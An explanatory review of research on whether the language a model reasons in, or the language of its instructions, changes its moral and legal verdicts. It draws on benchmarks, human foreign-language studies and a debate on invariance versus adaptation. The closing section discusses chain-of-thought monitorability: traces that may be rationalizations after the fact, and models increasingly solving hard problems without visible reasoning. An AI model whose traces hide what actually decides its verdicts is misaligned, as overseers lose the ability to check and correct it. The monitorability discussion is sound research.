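The new translations also reduced the matched shift (the change from English/English to Chinese/Chinese) from 5.6 points of extra leniency to 2.6. Li and colleagues call the result close to the original because the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.188). But the confidence interval for that difference runs from about zero to 7.4 points, so the original translations may have produced much of the leniency that an ordinary comparison of English and Chinese prompts would find.

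### How much the trace decides

To see how much the content of the trace affects the verdict, Li and colleagues paired each of eight models' English-reasoning and Chinese-reasoning outputs for the same story, keeping the story's language fixed. They measured how similar the paired texts were using the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The verdict differed between the two outputs in 19.34% of all pairs, 14.47% of the quarter with the most similar traces, and 2.93% of the 1,092 pairs in which both the traces and the explanations were very similar.

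The verdict seems to move with the reasoning language for two reasons. When the content of the reasoning changes, the verdict often changes with it. A few verdicts also flip when the reasoning is very similar, and these flips may come from the final step, in which the model turns its reasoning into a verdict.

The drop to 2.93% is at least partly automatic. The model writes its explanation after its verdict, to defend it, so an explanation of why the sister was wrong is unlikely to be very similar to one of why she was not. Selecting pairs with similar explanations therefore selects pairs with the same verdict, whatever role the trace played. The accompanying regression is consistent with this, with coefficients of −1.73 for similarity between explanations and −0.20 for similarity between traces.

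The fall from 19.34% to 14.47% is a fairer measure, and it is modest. Even that comparison is imperfect, since a trace often ends by stating its conclusion. Two traces about the same shared shower or secret daughter will also get a high similarity score because they share a subject, even if one treats a consideration as decisive and the other dismisses it.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tests the influence of the trace more directly for a different kind of decision, whether reasoning models refuse or comply with harmful and harmless requests. For each of four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the eventual decision from the hidden state at the first token of the trace, before any visible reasoning. Given one request that the model went on to refuse and one that it answered, the classifier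 ranked the two correctly 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. A classifier that saw only the first word did little better than chance, so the predictive information was in the hidden state rather than the text.

Ri and colleagues also cut traces short at various points and had the model write eight final answers from each shortened trace. They measured disagreement among these answers with 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals, which is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they are evenly split between refusing and complying. After the first 20% of a trace, the average was already below 0.2, about the level for a 95-to-5 split. Between 15% and 34% of traces contained a passage that swung from refusing to complying or back, but 71% to 92% of these swings had no significant effect on the outcome. When the researchers turned reasoning off, 70% to 97% of requests still got the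 same majority decision.

*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* cites this work as showing that reasoning tokens do not matter for safety judgments, and as a reason to doubt that reasoning in Japanese would improve them. That is a little too strong, because the trace had a small influence on refusals. Up to 30% of the decisions changed when reasoning was on, and of the few passages that had a significant effect, 87% to 98% moved the decision in the direction the text implied.

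What holds for refusals may not hold for family quarrels. Developers train models heavily on what to refuse, and many requests are easy to classify. Ri and colleagues cite studies of other reasoning tasks in which early predictions of the answer work well on easy questions but much less well on hard ones. A dilemma on which Reddit readers split almost evenly is probably closer to a hard question.

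If moral verdicts did behave like refusals, however, the experiment with English and Chinese would need a different interpretation. The instruction to be a native Chinese speaker is in the prompt, so it affects the hidden state before the model writes any Chinese. It could shift the verdict at that point, and the Chinese trace would then mostly elaborate on it. That would explain why Ernie's verdicts changed with the instruction while the trace stayed in Chinese, and it would fit the leniency of the two models that write no trace. Running Ri and colleagues' classifier on the 847 Reddit posts under each instruction would show how much of the shift is present before the reasoning starts.

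### Judging in a foreign language

People also give different moral verdicts in a foreign language, and Li and colleagues suggest that their models show something similar. The best-known experiment used the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to save five people from a runaway train is to push a heavy man in front of it. In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) gave the dilemma to 725 native speakers of Spanish or English, some in their native language and some in the other. The share who would push the man rose from 18% in the native language to 44% in the foreign one.

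Confusion did not explain this result. Random answers would move approval towards 50%, which would raise the 18% figure but lower approval of diverting the train with a switch so that it kills one person instead of five. Costa and colleagues found that approval of using the switch was almost the same in the native language (81%) and the foreign one (80%). The culture attached to a language did not explain the result either. English speakers were more willing to push the man when asked in Spanish (40%) than in English (18%), and Spanish speakers were more willing when asked in English (47%) than in Spanish (19%).

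*How Foreign Language Shapes Moral Judgment* (Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian, 2015) is a closer parallel to leniency towards a stranger's conduct than studies of willingness to push someone off a bridge. Students rated the wrongness of relatively harmless violations, such as consensual incest, from 0 to 9. Native German speakers averaged 4.91 in German and 3.57 in English, and native Italian speakers averaged 6.55 in Italian and 5.40 in English. In a second Italian group, the difference (8.47 in Italian against 7.75 in English) appeared only for the two scenarios that upset people less in English than in Italian.

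Psychologists disagree about why people's moral verdicts change in a foreign language. Costa and colleagues proposed that a foreign language weakens the emotional reaction to the act. *Thinking More or Feeling Less?* (Hayakawa, Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2017) reports six experiments testing whether the cause is weaker emotion or more careful thought. The results favored weaker emotion.

*The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* (Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian, 2015) found evidence against the emotional explanation. Among native Chinese speakers, 22.2% of those who read the footbridge dilemma in English would push the man, against 9.7% of those who read it in Chinese. The English readers reported less distress about both the footbridge and the switch dilemmas, but their answers differed from the Chinese readers' only on the footbridge, and distress did not account for the difference.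 Geipel and colleagues suggest instead that social rules come to mind less easily in a foreign language because people learned them in their native one. A foreign language doesn't always make people more lenient. In *Foreign language affects the contribution of intentions and outcomes to moral judgment* (Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian, 2016), it made evaluations more positive in one study and less positive in another, because people gave less weight to intentions relative to outcomes.

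The human effect may also be smaller than the early experiments suggest. Geipel and colleagues pooled their three studies and estimated a medium-sized effect for the footbridge dilemma (d = 0.52, where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations). But *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a meta-analysis that found a significant effect only for dilemmas involving direct contact with the victim, and that effect was below the usual threshold for a small one. The effect also shrinks with proficiency. Costa and colleagues found an increase of 32 percentage points in less proficient speakers and 20 in more proficient ones. In *Meanness trumps language*, Flexas, López-Penadés and colleagues (2023) found no effect of language in 52 people who had grown up with both Catalan and Spanish.

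If models followed the human pattern, they would be more lenient in a foreign language, which would be Chinese for Claude or Grok and presumably English for DeepSeek or Ernie. The nine models therefore allow the same kind of crossed comparison that Costa and colleagues made with Spanish and English speakers. The table gives the average change in "wrong" verdicts on the Chinese set when the models reasoned in Chinese instead of English, calculated from the published rates.

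| Where the developer is based | English stories | Chinese stories |
|---|---|---|
| China (DeepSeek, Ernie, GLM, Qwen) | −8.3 | −5.7 |
| Elsewhere (Claude, GPT-OSS, Grok, Magistral, Nemotron) | −3.6 | −0.7 |

The Chinese-built models became more lenient when they reasoned in Chinese, the opposite of what the human effect predicts, and they shifted more than the other models. Most of the difference between the groups comes from Ernie, which became much more lenient, and Nemotron, which became harsher. Without those two, both groups shift by about 5.7 points on English stories and 3.6 to 3.9 points on Chinese ones. Whether Chinese was likely to be the model's stronger language made no difference.

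The results of Touchent's nuclear game also fit poorly with the effect seen in humans. If rules come to mind less easily in a foreign language, Claude should have launched more readily when it reasoned in Japanese, but it launched far less.

One objection is that "native" has no clear meaning for a program that learned several languages at once. The same problem arises for people who grow up with two languages, and *Moral Judgement in Early Bilinguals* reports that their answers depend on which language is dominant. The Chinese-built models also learned from a great deal of English, so English might be their dominant language. The parallel with people would then still hold for Qwen and GLM, which reasoned in English almost every time the instruction asked for it. This explanation fits DeepSeek poorly, since it kept reasoning in Chinese about a quarter of the time. It fits Ernie even worse,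 since Ernie mostly kept reasoning in Chinese and became more lenient in it than any other model.

An explanation that applies to all nine models fits better. They may have learned from Chinese text to excuse the kinds of conduct in these stories, or the phrase "native Chinese speaker" may prompt them to adopt a forgiving persona. An experimenter could distinguish these possibilities by keeping the phrase and asking for an English reasoning trace, or by dropping the phrase and starting the trace in Chinese with a prefill.

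## Legal verdicts and the application of written rules

Many legal questions have an agreed correct answer, which moral dilemmas lack. Since October 2021, for example, section 308 of the German Civil Code has voided any clause in a standard employment contract that forbids employees to assign their wage claims to someone else. If a model strikes down such a clause when it reasons in German but upholds it when it reasons in Chinese, its Chinese verdict is wrong. But legislators write a statute in a particular language, and some of its terms may have no equivalent in the language the model reasons in.

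### Where the answer key comes from

Researchers take their answer keys mainly from court decisions and from the reference answers that law teachers write for exams. Both are more open to dispute than the answer to an arithmetic problem. *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) contains 340 law exams from the University of Zurich, with professors' reference answers to the open questions. To check the grading, three experts with Swiss master's degrees in law each rated the same 50 answers from 0 to 10. Their ratings differed by 1.95 points on average. If a model's score drops by a point or two on this scale when the language changes, the drop may be no larger than the disagreement between two qualified graders.

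Court records can contain the answers that models are tested on. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested nine models on court decisions from five countries, using labels from the court registries. A keyword search identified the type of a Dutch document 96% of the time, because the document usually names its own type. When Ovcharov masked the telltale words, one model's accuracy fell from 100% to 52%. Predicting the outcome of a French case from its facts alone was much harder. Seven of the models were right 30% to 41% of the time, while always naming the most common outcome would have scored 32%.

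Scoring errors can also look like language effects. An earlier version of Ovcharov's scoring program marked answers wrong if they contained accented Czech letters, which understated accuracy on one Czech task by up to 90 points.

### A term that translates badly

German law students learn to write in *Gutachtenstil*, in which the conclusion follows the reasoning. Judges use *Urteilsstil*, which puts the result first. *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, translates *Gutachtenstil* as "appraisal style" in its glossary and explains the order. An English reader who saw only the translation might not realize that the conclusion comes last. A model that reasoned in English about a German exam question could make a similar mistake and put its conclusion in the wrong place, even if it got the law right.

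Terms in statutes cause the same trouble, but models do not always do better in the original language. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) tested GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions about Taiwanese law, in the original and in English and Simplified Chinese translations. Average accuracy was similar across the versions, but accuracy on individual statutes varied. GPT-4o did better in English on the act that requires public servants to declare their property. The researchers attribute this to the act drawing heavily on American ethics law, so that its terms have exact English counterparts. The Simplified Chinese translation often replaced formal terms with everyday ones, which helped GPT-4o on questions about the estate and gift tax.

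These explanations came after the results, and the experiment changed only the input language. Still, they suggest that the best language for a legal question may depend on where the statute's concepts came from.

### Saudi verdicts reasoned in Arabic and in English

*ALARB* (Abu Shairah, AlHarbi and colleagues, 2025) tested how the language a model reasons in affects its predictions of court verdicts. Its dataset contains 13,344 commercial cases from Saudi Arabia, each with the facts, the court's reasoning, the articles of law it cited and its verdict. For this test, a model receives the facts and the cited articles, writes out its reasoning and predicts the verdict. GPT-4o then compares the prediction with the court's decision and labels the prediction correct, partially correct or incorrect.

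The models normally had to reason and answer in Arabic. For one experiment, Abu Shairah and colleagues drew 100 cases at random and told two models to do both in English. They had GPT-4o translate only the courts' verdicts, because translating whole cases had produced poor legal text. The facts and the articles stayed in Arabic, but the answer language, the answer key and the sample of cases changed. The table gives percentages of verdicts.

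| Model | Language of reasoning and verdict | Cases | Correct | Partially correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Arabic | 1,329 | 46.0 | 28.8 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4o | English | 100 | 45 | 27 | 28 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Arabic | 1,329 | 29.6 | 40.8 | 29.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | English | 100 | 39 | 32 | 29 |

GPT-4o did about equally well in English and Arabic, while Gemma's share of fully correct verdicts was 9.4 percentage points higher in English. Abu Shairah and colleagues suggest that Gemma benefits greatly from reasoning in English, though they call for more research. With only 100 cases, the standard error is nearly 5 points, so the gain is of borderline statistical significance. Scoring the same 100 cases in Arabic would have given a fairer comparison.

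Gemma's share of incorrect verdicts was almost the same in both languages, and its gain in correct verdicts in English came from a smaller share of partially correct ones. Abu Shairah and colleagues report that partially correct verdicts mostly differ from the court's in minor matters of style and expression. Gemma may therefore have reached the right outcome no more often in English, but worded it more like the translated verdict.

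In another of their tests, 29.9% of GPT-4o's verdicts were incorrect when it saw only the facts, but only 2.7% were incorrect when it also received the court's own reasoning. Some of this drop is unsurprising, because a court's reasoning often comes close to stating the result. But errors rose steadily as the researchers removed the court's final steps, which suggests that models use the argument. A natural next step would be to supply the same argument in a good English translation, as the Munich researchers did with mathematics traces.

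### Judging Chinese legal answers

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LegalRewardBench*, also held the input fixed and changed the reasoning language, with newer models and more questions. They gave each model a Chinese legal question and two answers, and asked which answer was better. Developers use models to make such judgments when they train other models on human preferences. The answer key was based on scoring guidelines and a check by Chinese law students. Each model judged all 1,331 pairs of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time.

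The table gives the percentage of correct choices when the researchers specified Chinese or English as the reasoning language. The decision tasks, which make up 296 of the pairs, include predicting prison sentences and case outcomes.

| Model | All tasks, Chinese | All tasks, English | Decision tasks, Chinese | Decision tasks, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.9 | 85.5 | 87.5 | 85.0 |
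| Kimi-K2.5 | 80.7 | 78.4 | 80.1 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.5 | 80.1 | 78.9 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.8 | 78.4 | 76.7 | 76.2 |
| GPT-4o | 74.6 | 75.0 | 76.2 | 79.1 |

Huang, Zhou and colleagues conclude that neither language has a consistent advantage. The table supports this, with the five models averaging 80.1% in Chinese and 79.5% in English. English does not have the accuracy advantage here that it has in many mathematics tests.

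Verdicts can change between languages even when accuracy is equal or the net shift is small. A model that is right 80% of the time in each language could give conflicting verdicts on anywhere from 0% to 40% of the cases, and the published averages do not show how often it did.

### Exams and contracts in several languages

Other legal tests compare languages without setting the language the models reason in. Fan and colleagues found that models scored higher on English exam questions than on German ones, and that small models had the widest gap. However, the English and German questions come from different exams. Fan and colleagues chose not to translate the questions because translation could change their legal meaning. Models also did worse on Swiss law than on international law, so harder law may explain part of the lower German score.

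Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning*, gave the same exams to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the multiple-choice questions, scores rose much more in English (from 48% to 74%) than in German (from 40% to 51%).

European Union law allows a cleaner comparison because the EU publishes official translations of the same texts. Ioannou and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash assign topics to EU laws in six languages, and its F1 scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.21. When it extracted key phrases from EU court judgments, it scored 3.79 out of 5 in Maltese, 3.77 in English and 3.32 in Greek. The model did not reliably do better in English, although neither task involved reaching a verdict.

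Ioannou and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to label clauses from online terms of service as clearly fair, potentially unfair or clearly unfair. With a plain instruction, it was right on 52% of the Polish clauses and 43% to 45% of the English, German and Italian ones. Its wrong labels were mostly too lenient. When told to ignore politeness and not to hesitate over a strong label, it was right on 66% in English, 65% in Polish, 63% in German and 61% in Italian. Changing the instruction raised accuracy by 13 to 22 points, more than the largest difference between languages, and English replaced Polish as the most accurate language.

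The model was instructed to return only a label, so the experiment measured immediate answers. The effect of reasoning about a Polish clause in English remains untested. Ioannou and colleagues did not set the reasoning language for the exams either, so those results leave the same question open.

Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes answered English exam questions in German, although it was instructed to use English. The researchers suspect that the German legal terms in the Swiss questions caused this. A language check on mathematics traces could miss this kind of switch.

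### When more reasoning makes a legal verdict worse

Reasoning in another language usually changes the length of the trace too, and in law a longer trace is not always better. Wardas (2026), in *When Reasoning Becomes Overthinking*, asked models whether clauses in German employment contracts were lawful, and varied the amount of reasoning. Accuracy fell as reasoning effort increased. GPT-4.1, which writes no long trace, had the highest macro F1, 0.60, ahead of the reasoning models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Wardas attributes the decline to models interpreting ambiguous terms increasingly broadly and critically as they reasoned more.

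*LLMs for Legal Subsumption in German Employment Contracts* (2025), an earlier study of the same kind of clause, found that giving models the full text of the relevant laws and rulings improved results moderately. Short examination guidelines distilled from those sources helped much more, especially in finding void clauses. Models may therefore benefit more from a narrower definition of an ambiguous term than from more time to reason about it.

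Other studies have found similar results. In *ContractEval* (2025), turning on reasoning lowered most models' F1 scores for finding risky clauses in commercial contracts. In *Too Fast, Too Shallow* (2026), a test of constitutional reasoning, medium-sized open models without long reasoning outperformed the open reasoning models.

But reasoning helps on some legal tasks. The reasoning version of an Alibaba model scored 67.3 out of 100 on 531 questions about German legal principles, and the non-reasoning version scored 63.3, according to *BenGER*. In the Chinese test by Huang, Zhou and colleagues, reasoning raised accuracy in four of five models, by less than two points each.

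Models judged moral dilemmas more leniently when they reasoned in Chinese, and one possible reason is that they deliberated more briefly. Shorter deliberation could also make them judge contract clauses more leniently, with no change in their grasp of the law. A fair experiment would compare the languages at several levels of reasoning effort.

### One rule in Korean and in English

Outside the courts, companies write lists of criteria, called rubrics, and have a model check whether a conversation meets each one. Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, tested whether the rubric's language changes the result. They used 12 criteria for someone counselling a person in distress, such as asking about the person's situation before giving advice.

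Each criterion had four versions, all written in both Korean and English. The affirmative and negated versions had the same meaning, as did the version with a condition and the version with an exception. Six inexpensive models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judged 60 real conversations, translated into Korean, and 144 short invented ones. Their verdict on each criterion was "met", "violated" or "not applicable".

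Han and Kim had no human verdicts to use as a key, so they measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of verdicts on which two judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each verdict. Suppose that two models both answer "met" 70% of the time, "violated" 20% and "not applicable" 10%. By chance they would agree on 54% of the verdicts (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01). If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is 0.31/0.46, or about 0.67. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

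The average kappa between models from different companies was 0.687 with Korean rubrics and 0.745 with English ones. The difference is unlikely to be chance (95% confidence interval 0.045 to 0.072), but it is modest. With the verdict shares in the example, it would amount to about three more disagreements per 100 verdicts with Korean rubrics. In the invented Korean conversations, the gap was much larger for some kinds of sentence.

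| Form of the rule | Korean rubric | English rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 0.827 | 0.892 |
| Negated | 0.505 | 0.784 |
| With a condition | 0.636 | 0.729 |
| With an exception | 0.597 | 0.729 |

Legal rules are full of negations, conditions and exceptions, so the results in these rows are a reason for caution in law too. Fan and colleagues found a related weakness on the Zurich exams, where models did markedly worse on negatively phrased multiple-choice questions.

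Han and Kim also counted language flips, in which the same model gave different verdicts on the same conversation under the Korean and English versions of a rule. The rate was 10.8% for affirmative rules and 15.0% to 15.7% for the other three forms. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) reports similar rates of 10.7% to 14.4% when models compared the quality of answers in English and then in Chinese or a mixture of the two.

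Unlike Li and colleagues, Han and Kim repeated some of their runs, which makes it possible to estimate how many verdicts would have flipped without a change of language. They ran 36 of the invented conversations three times and computed Fleiss' kappa, which extends the measure to more than two sets of verdicts. It ranged from 0.74 for GPT-5.4 nano to 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and five of the six models reached at least 0.85. If chance agreement is about one half, identical runs would differ on roughly 13% of verdicts for GPT-5.4 nano and 1.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The two models' language flip rates were 20.9% and 7.9%. On this rough estimate, instability explains more than half of the flips for GPT-5.4 nano and about a fifth for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and language or translation accounts for the rest.

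### What the rubric test shows about reasoning

Han and Kim turned reasoning off or set it to the lowest level in all six models, so their experiment did not test the effect of long reasoning traces in Korean. It shows that the language of the rules and instructions can change a verdict that a model gives with little or no reasoning.

The study includes a small test of written reasoning. In the main runs, the models had to write a one-sentence rationale before each verdict, and the request for it was in the language of the rubric. In a baseline where they gave only the verdict, agreement (average kappa) was 0.55 with Korean rubrics and 0.71 with English ones. With rationales, it rose to 0.64 and 0.78, so the gap narrowed only from 0.16 to 0.14. Most of the gap was therefore there before the models wrote any reasoning, and the brief Korean rationales did not widen it.

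In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 got the facts right but applied the rule backwards. The Korean rule forbade the counsellor to finish the last turn without summarizing the conversation. The model correctly wrote that the counsellor had summarized it, then returned "violated". It returned "met" for both English versions of the rule and for the affirmative Korean version.

For the same criterion, Han and Kim found 25 combinations of model and conversation where the verdict changed between the affirmative and negated Korean rules but not between the English ones. In 23 of them, the negated Korean rule produced the verdict that differed from the other three.

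Longer reasoning might catch such errors. Claude Opus 5.5, which Han and Kim ran as a reference with some reasoning on, changed its verdict between the affirmative and negated Korean rules in 3.5% of cases, compared with 3.8% to 24.3% for the six models across both pairs of equivalent forms. But it is a larger model, and 9.5% of its verdicts were missing, mostly because it reached the output limit. Claude also drafted all the rules, and nobody checked them by hand before the experiment, so clumsy Korean negation could explain part of the effect.

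### The experiment nobody has run on law

No published legal experiment seems to vary the input language and the reasoning language separately, as Li and colleagues did for moral dilemmas. The Saudi and Chinese tests come closest, but both keep the input in its original language. They can show what happens when a model reasons in English about an Arabic case, but not whether reasoning in Arabic about an English translation would have the opposite effect.

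European Union law would suit such an experiment because it has official translations, so researchers wouldn't need to make their own. A model reasoning in English about a French text could still make the kind of translation errors that Saji and colleagues found in mathematics, but researchers could use the answer key to catch them.

An answer key would show whether a change in verdicts between languages makes a model more accurate, which the moral experiments cannot do. Suppose that 40 of 100 contract clauses are void. A model reasoning in German strikes down 40 clauses, of which 30 are void, so it makes 20 mistakes: 10 valid clauses struck down and 10 void ones upheld. When it reasons in Chinese, it strikes down only 25. If all 25 are void, it makes 15 mistakes, but if only 18 are void, it makes 29. The net shift towards leniency is 15 points in both cases, so the key is needed to tell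 whether accuracy improved.

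## Should a verdict depend on the reasoning language?

When a model's verdict on a contract clause changes with its reasoning language, a statute or court ruling can often show which verdict is wrong. No such text exists for a family quarrel, and people disagree about whether a change of verdict is a fault. Li and colleagues leave the decision to model designers and regulators, because some settings need consistency and others need local adaptation. Both sides have good arguments, but most concern the language the user writes in and are much weaker when applied to the language the model reasons in.

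### The argument for the same verdict

The argument for invariance, the view that a verdict should not change with the language, has three premises:

1. The facts of a case are the same whatever language the model reasons in.
2. The norms that apply to the case are the same too.
3. The same facts and norms support the same verdict.

If all three hold, a model whose verdict changes with the reasoning language is wrong at least once.

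The premise about facts is more secure for the reasoning language than for the input language. Translating a story can alter it, but changing only the reasoning language leaves the prompt unchanged. A model may still misread a Hindi story when it reasons in English, but that mistake is no reason to accept its verdict. The premise about norms holds for a similar reason. German law governs a German employment contract even if the model reasons in Chinese. Family duties may differ between Seoul and Sydney, but the model's reasoning language doesn't change where the family lives.

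The third premise is the easiest to doubt. Some dilemmas are so evenly balanced that a sensible person could decide either way, so two verdicts can conflict without either being a mistake.

A separate argument from fairness holds despite this doubt. Two people who did the same thing should not get different verdicts for a reason that has nothing to do with either of them. Random variation between runs is less of a problem because everyone faces the same odds, whereas a change in severity makes the odds depend on the reasoning language. On the same English posts, Ernie condemned about 21 more people in every 100 when told to reason in English than in Chinese. Li and colleagues stress that users don't know they are getting these different verdicts, so they can't discount the verdict or ask for a second one.

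Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, however. For example, a model could consistently judge every family by the habits of an English-language forum. A developer who makes verdicts the same across reasoning languages still has to decide which verdict to keep, and the easiest choice is the English one.

### The argument for adapting

The argument for adaptation is that the right verdict sometimes depends on a culture or legal system, and a user's language is evidence of both, so a model should take that language into account when it judges. Lee and colleagues defend a version of this argument, holding that models should reason within the user's linguistic and cultural context and account for local values.

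The first step is obvious in law. It is more controversial in morality, but someone who believes that the same moral principles apply everywhere can accept much of it, because local custom is one of the facts of a case. For example, where adult children normally give their parents part of their wages, the parents may have saved less because they expected that money. A child who stops paying then harms them more than the same child would elsewhere.

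Language is weaker evidence of culture than the argument needs. Lee and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they use language as a proxy for culture and count every region where people speak it. Spanish therefore covers Madrid, Mexico City and Buenos Aires, which have different laws and, on many questions, different customs.

Defenders of adaptation can also point out that people's moral verdicts shift in a foreign language, but the experiments showing this give adaptation little support. In the footbridge experiment, English speakers using Spanish and Spanish speakers using English shifted the same way, so they were not adopting the values of the culture whose language they were using. A tendency also isn't justified just because it is common among people. A litigant in Belgium could fairly complain if the outcome depended on whether a bilingual judge had thought about the file in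 French or Dutch. Li and colleagues suggest that the human parallel may mean the models' shifts are not an alignment failure, but they think the safety concern remains either way.

### What each language tells the model about the user

Even if the argument for adaptation succeeds, it supports adapting to the input language. Users usually choose the language they write in, so it carries some information about them. The reasoning language usually comes from the model's training or from an operator, meaning the company that runs a service on the model. Let u be the user's background, x the full prompt and r the reasoning language. If r depends only on the prompt and on things unrelated to the individual user, then

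P(u | x, r) = P(u | x)

Once the model has the prompt, the reasoning language adds no information about the user. Suppose that 60% of the people who ask a chatbot about inheritance in Spanish live in Mexico. If the chatbot then reasons in English, as DeepSeek-R1 did on every Spanish mathematics problem in one test, the probability that the user lives in Mexico is still 60%. The use of English is evidence about DeepSeek's training, so a verdict that changes because of it has not adapted to the user.

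Operators can impose a language just as arbitrarily. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a guide for developers, gives an example instruction that makes Claude answer in French whatever language the user writes in. A Portuguese worker using such a service would get French answers because of the operator's setting. The guide also suggests asking for "idiomatic speech as if it were a native speaker" to make the writing more fluent. A similar phrase in the instruction for the English–Chinese experiment may have changed some verdicts by itself. An operator who only wants better French might therefore change the verdicts too, although nobody seems to have tested this.

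A verdict can reasonably depend on the reasoning language when the choice of language reflects knowledge about the user. A service for tenants in Seoul might set the reasoning language to Korean because all its users live there. But the operator could instead state in the prompt that the users live in South Korea, which is more precise and works whatever language the model reasons in.

A better reason to let the reasoning language matter is that it may help the model recall facts. Ye and colleagues found that models recalled cultural facts more accurately when they reasoned in a language associated with the culture. This supports choosing the reasoning language to suit the subject of the question rather than the user's language. Choosing it this way is also compatible with invariance. If a model reasons in Korean, recalls a custom it had missed in English and changes its verdict, it has corrected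 a mistake about the facts.

### Three hard cases

A tenant in Seoul asks in English whether her landlord may keep her *jeonse*, the large deposit that some Korean tenants pay instead of monthly rent. Korean law decides the answer. Her use of English is misleading evidence about which law applies, and the word *jeonse* and her mention of Seoul are far better evidence. The reasoning language should not change the verdict, but it may affect the quality of the reasoning. A model reasoning in English could treat the money as an ordinary security deposit of a month or two's rent and apply the wrong rules. If her question gave no sign of where she lived, the model should ask.

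In the second case, a woman in Vancouver writes in Chinese. If she asks about her lease or her job, Chinese law is irrelevant. A family question is harder. Suppose she asks whether her adult daughter was wrong to refuse to take in a grandmother, and the daughter puts the same question to the same model in English. A model that adapts to each user's language could tell the mother that her daughter was wrong and tell the daughter that she was not. Each woman's language is some evidence of what she expects from her family, but the question concerns one act that affects them both. The model would do better to tell both women that their expectations may differ, and to judge the act with both sets of expectations in mind.

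The third case is the paternity test that the wealthy parents demanded, on which reasonable people disagree. Suppose a model condemns the parents in 52 of 100 runs when it reasons in English and in 47 when it reasons in Chinese. Its most common verdict differs between the two languages, yet "close to evenly balanced" would be an accurate answer in both. If the numbers were 80 and 30, no single summary would fit both, and the gap would need an explanation. When the verdicts are nearly balanced, much of the harm comes from forcing them into one word. However, some users who asked for a verdict will find a balanced answer evasive.

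OpenAI's published policy partly supports both sides. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says that AI should respect local laws and reflect cultural norms and values. It also says that localizing OpenAI's consumer products may affect language or tone but cannot change the substance or balance of facts. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, also bars localization from overriding the spec's more binding principles, except where the law requires it. Under these rules, the tenant in Seoul should get an answer based on Korean law, and the facts should be the same in every language. A verdict on the paternity test is neither a fact nor a matter of tone, so the rules don't settle it. The 2026 statement does not mention the language of the model's reasoning.

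### Reasoning the user can read

Some researchers argue, apart from any concern about culture, that models should reason in the user's language because users can check reasoning only if they can read it. Qi and colleagues consider reasoning in the user's language as important as accuracy, because users may lose trust in a model if they can't read its reasoning, even when its answer is right. Lee and colleagues make the same argument for moral questions.

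In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model grade the legibility of reasoning traces from 0 to 4. A trace in a different language from the prompt scores 0, the same as gibberish. They assume that the first person to check a model's output is the person who wrote the prompt. All five models they tested, including DeepSeek-R1, scored at least 97% of the maximum. But the questions came from mostly English benchmarks, so these scores are a poor guide to what a Thai user could read.

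None of the three groups measured whether people who can read a trace catch more mistakes, and there are several objections to the argument.

Translation may be enough for readers who don't know the language of the trace. Emmons and colleagues also grade coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the answer. A trace in a foreign language can get full marks if an expert who translates it finds every step. Users of the leading commercial models already depend on something like translation, because they see at most a summary of the trace. The newest Anthropic models return a summary only if the developer requests it, and some may refuse to reproduce their reasoning in the answer. Changing the language of the hidden trace would not make it more readable for these users.

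A translated summary can still mislead on moral questions. If a model reasons in English about an "obligation" to a parent, a Korean summary might use the word for filial duty. The reader would then think the model had considered filial duty when it had not.

The reader of a reasoning trace may also be someone other than the user. A company's safety staff may read English but not Lao, so they would find it harder to check a trace written in Lao to match the user's language. Emmons and colleagues describe legibility to humans as a lower bound on how well a model can be monitored, since an AI monitor may understand traces that a person can't.

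A more serious objection is that a readable trace may not show what produced the verdict. Emmons and colleagues say that nobody can directly measure whether a trace reflects the model's actual computation, and that on an easy task it may be a rationalization after the fact. They therefore grade only traces from hard tasks that the model got right. That method doesn't fit Reddit dilemmas, which have no right answer and which models can judge without writing a trace. Models are also increasingly solving hard problems without visible reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), researchers link this ability partly to better pretraining and expect it to make more intelligent models harder to monitor through their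 traces.

Lee and colleagues provide some direct evidence on moral questions. Their model first chose the moral grounds that suited a dilemma, and annotators then checked how many appeared in its reasoning. Before training, the reasoning included 52% of the chosen grounds in English and 32% in Chinese. Training raised the shares to 61% and 37%, but some traces mentioned more grounds without weighing them against each other, so a user reading them might not be able to tell which consideration decided the verdict.

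Even so, a user who can read the trace could catch a simpler kind of error, such as the model mistaking the pregnant girlfriend for the son's wife. To catch such an error, the user only needs the trace to show how the model read the facts.

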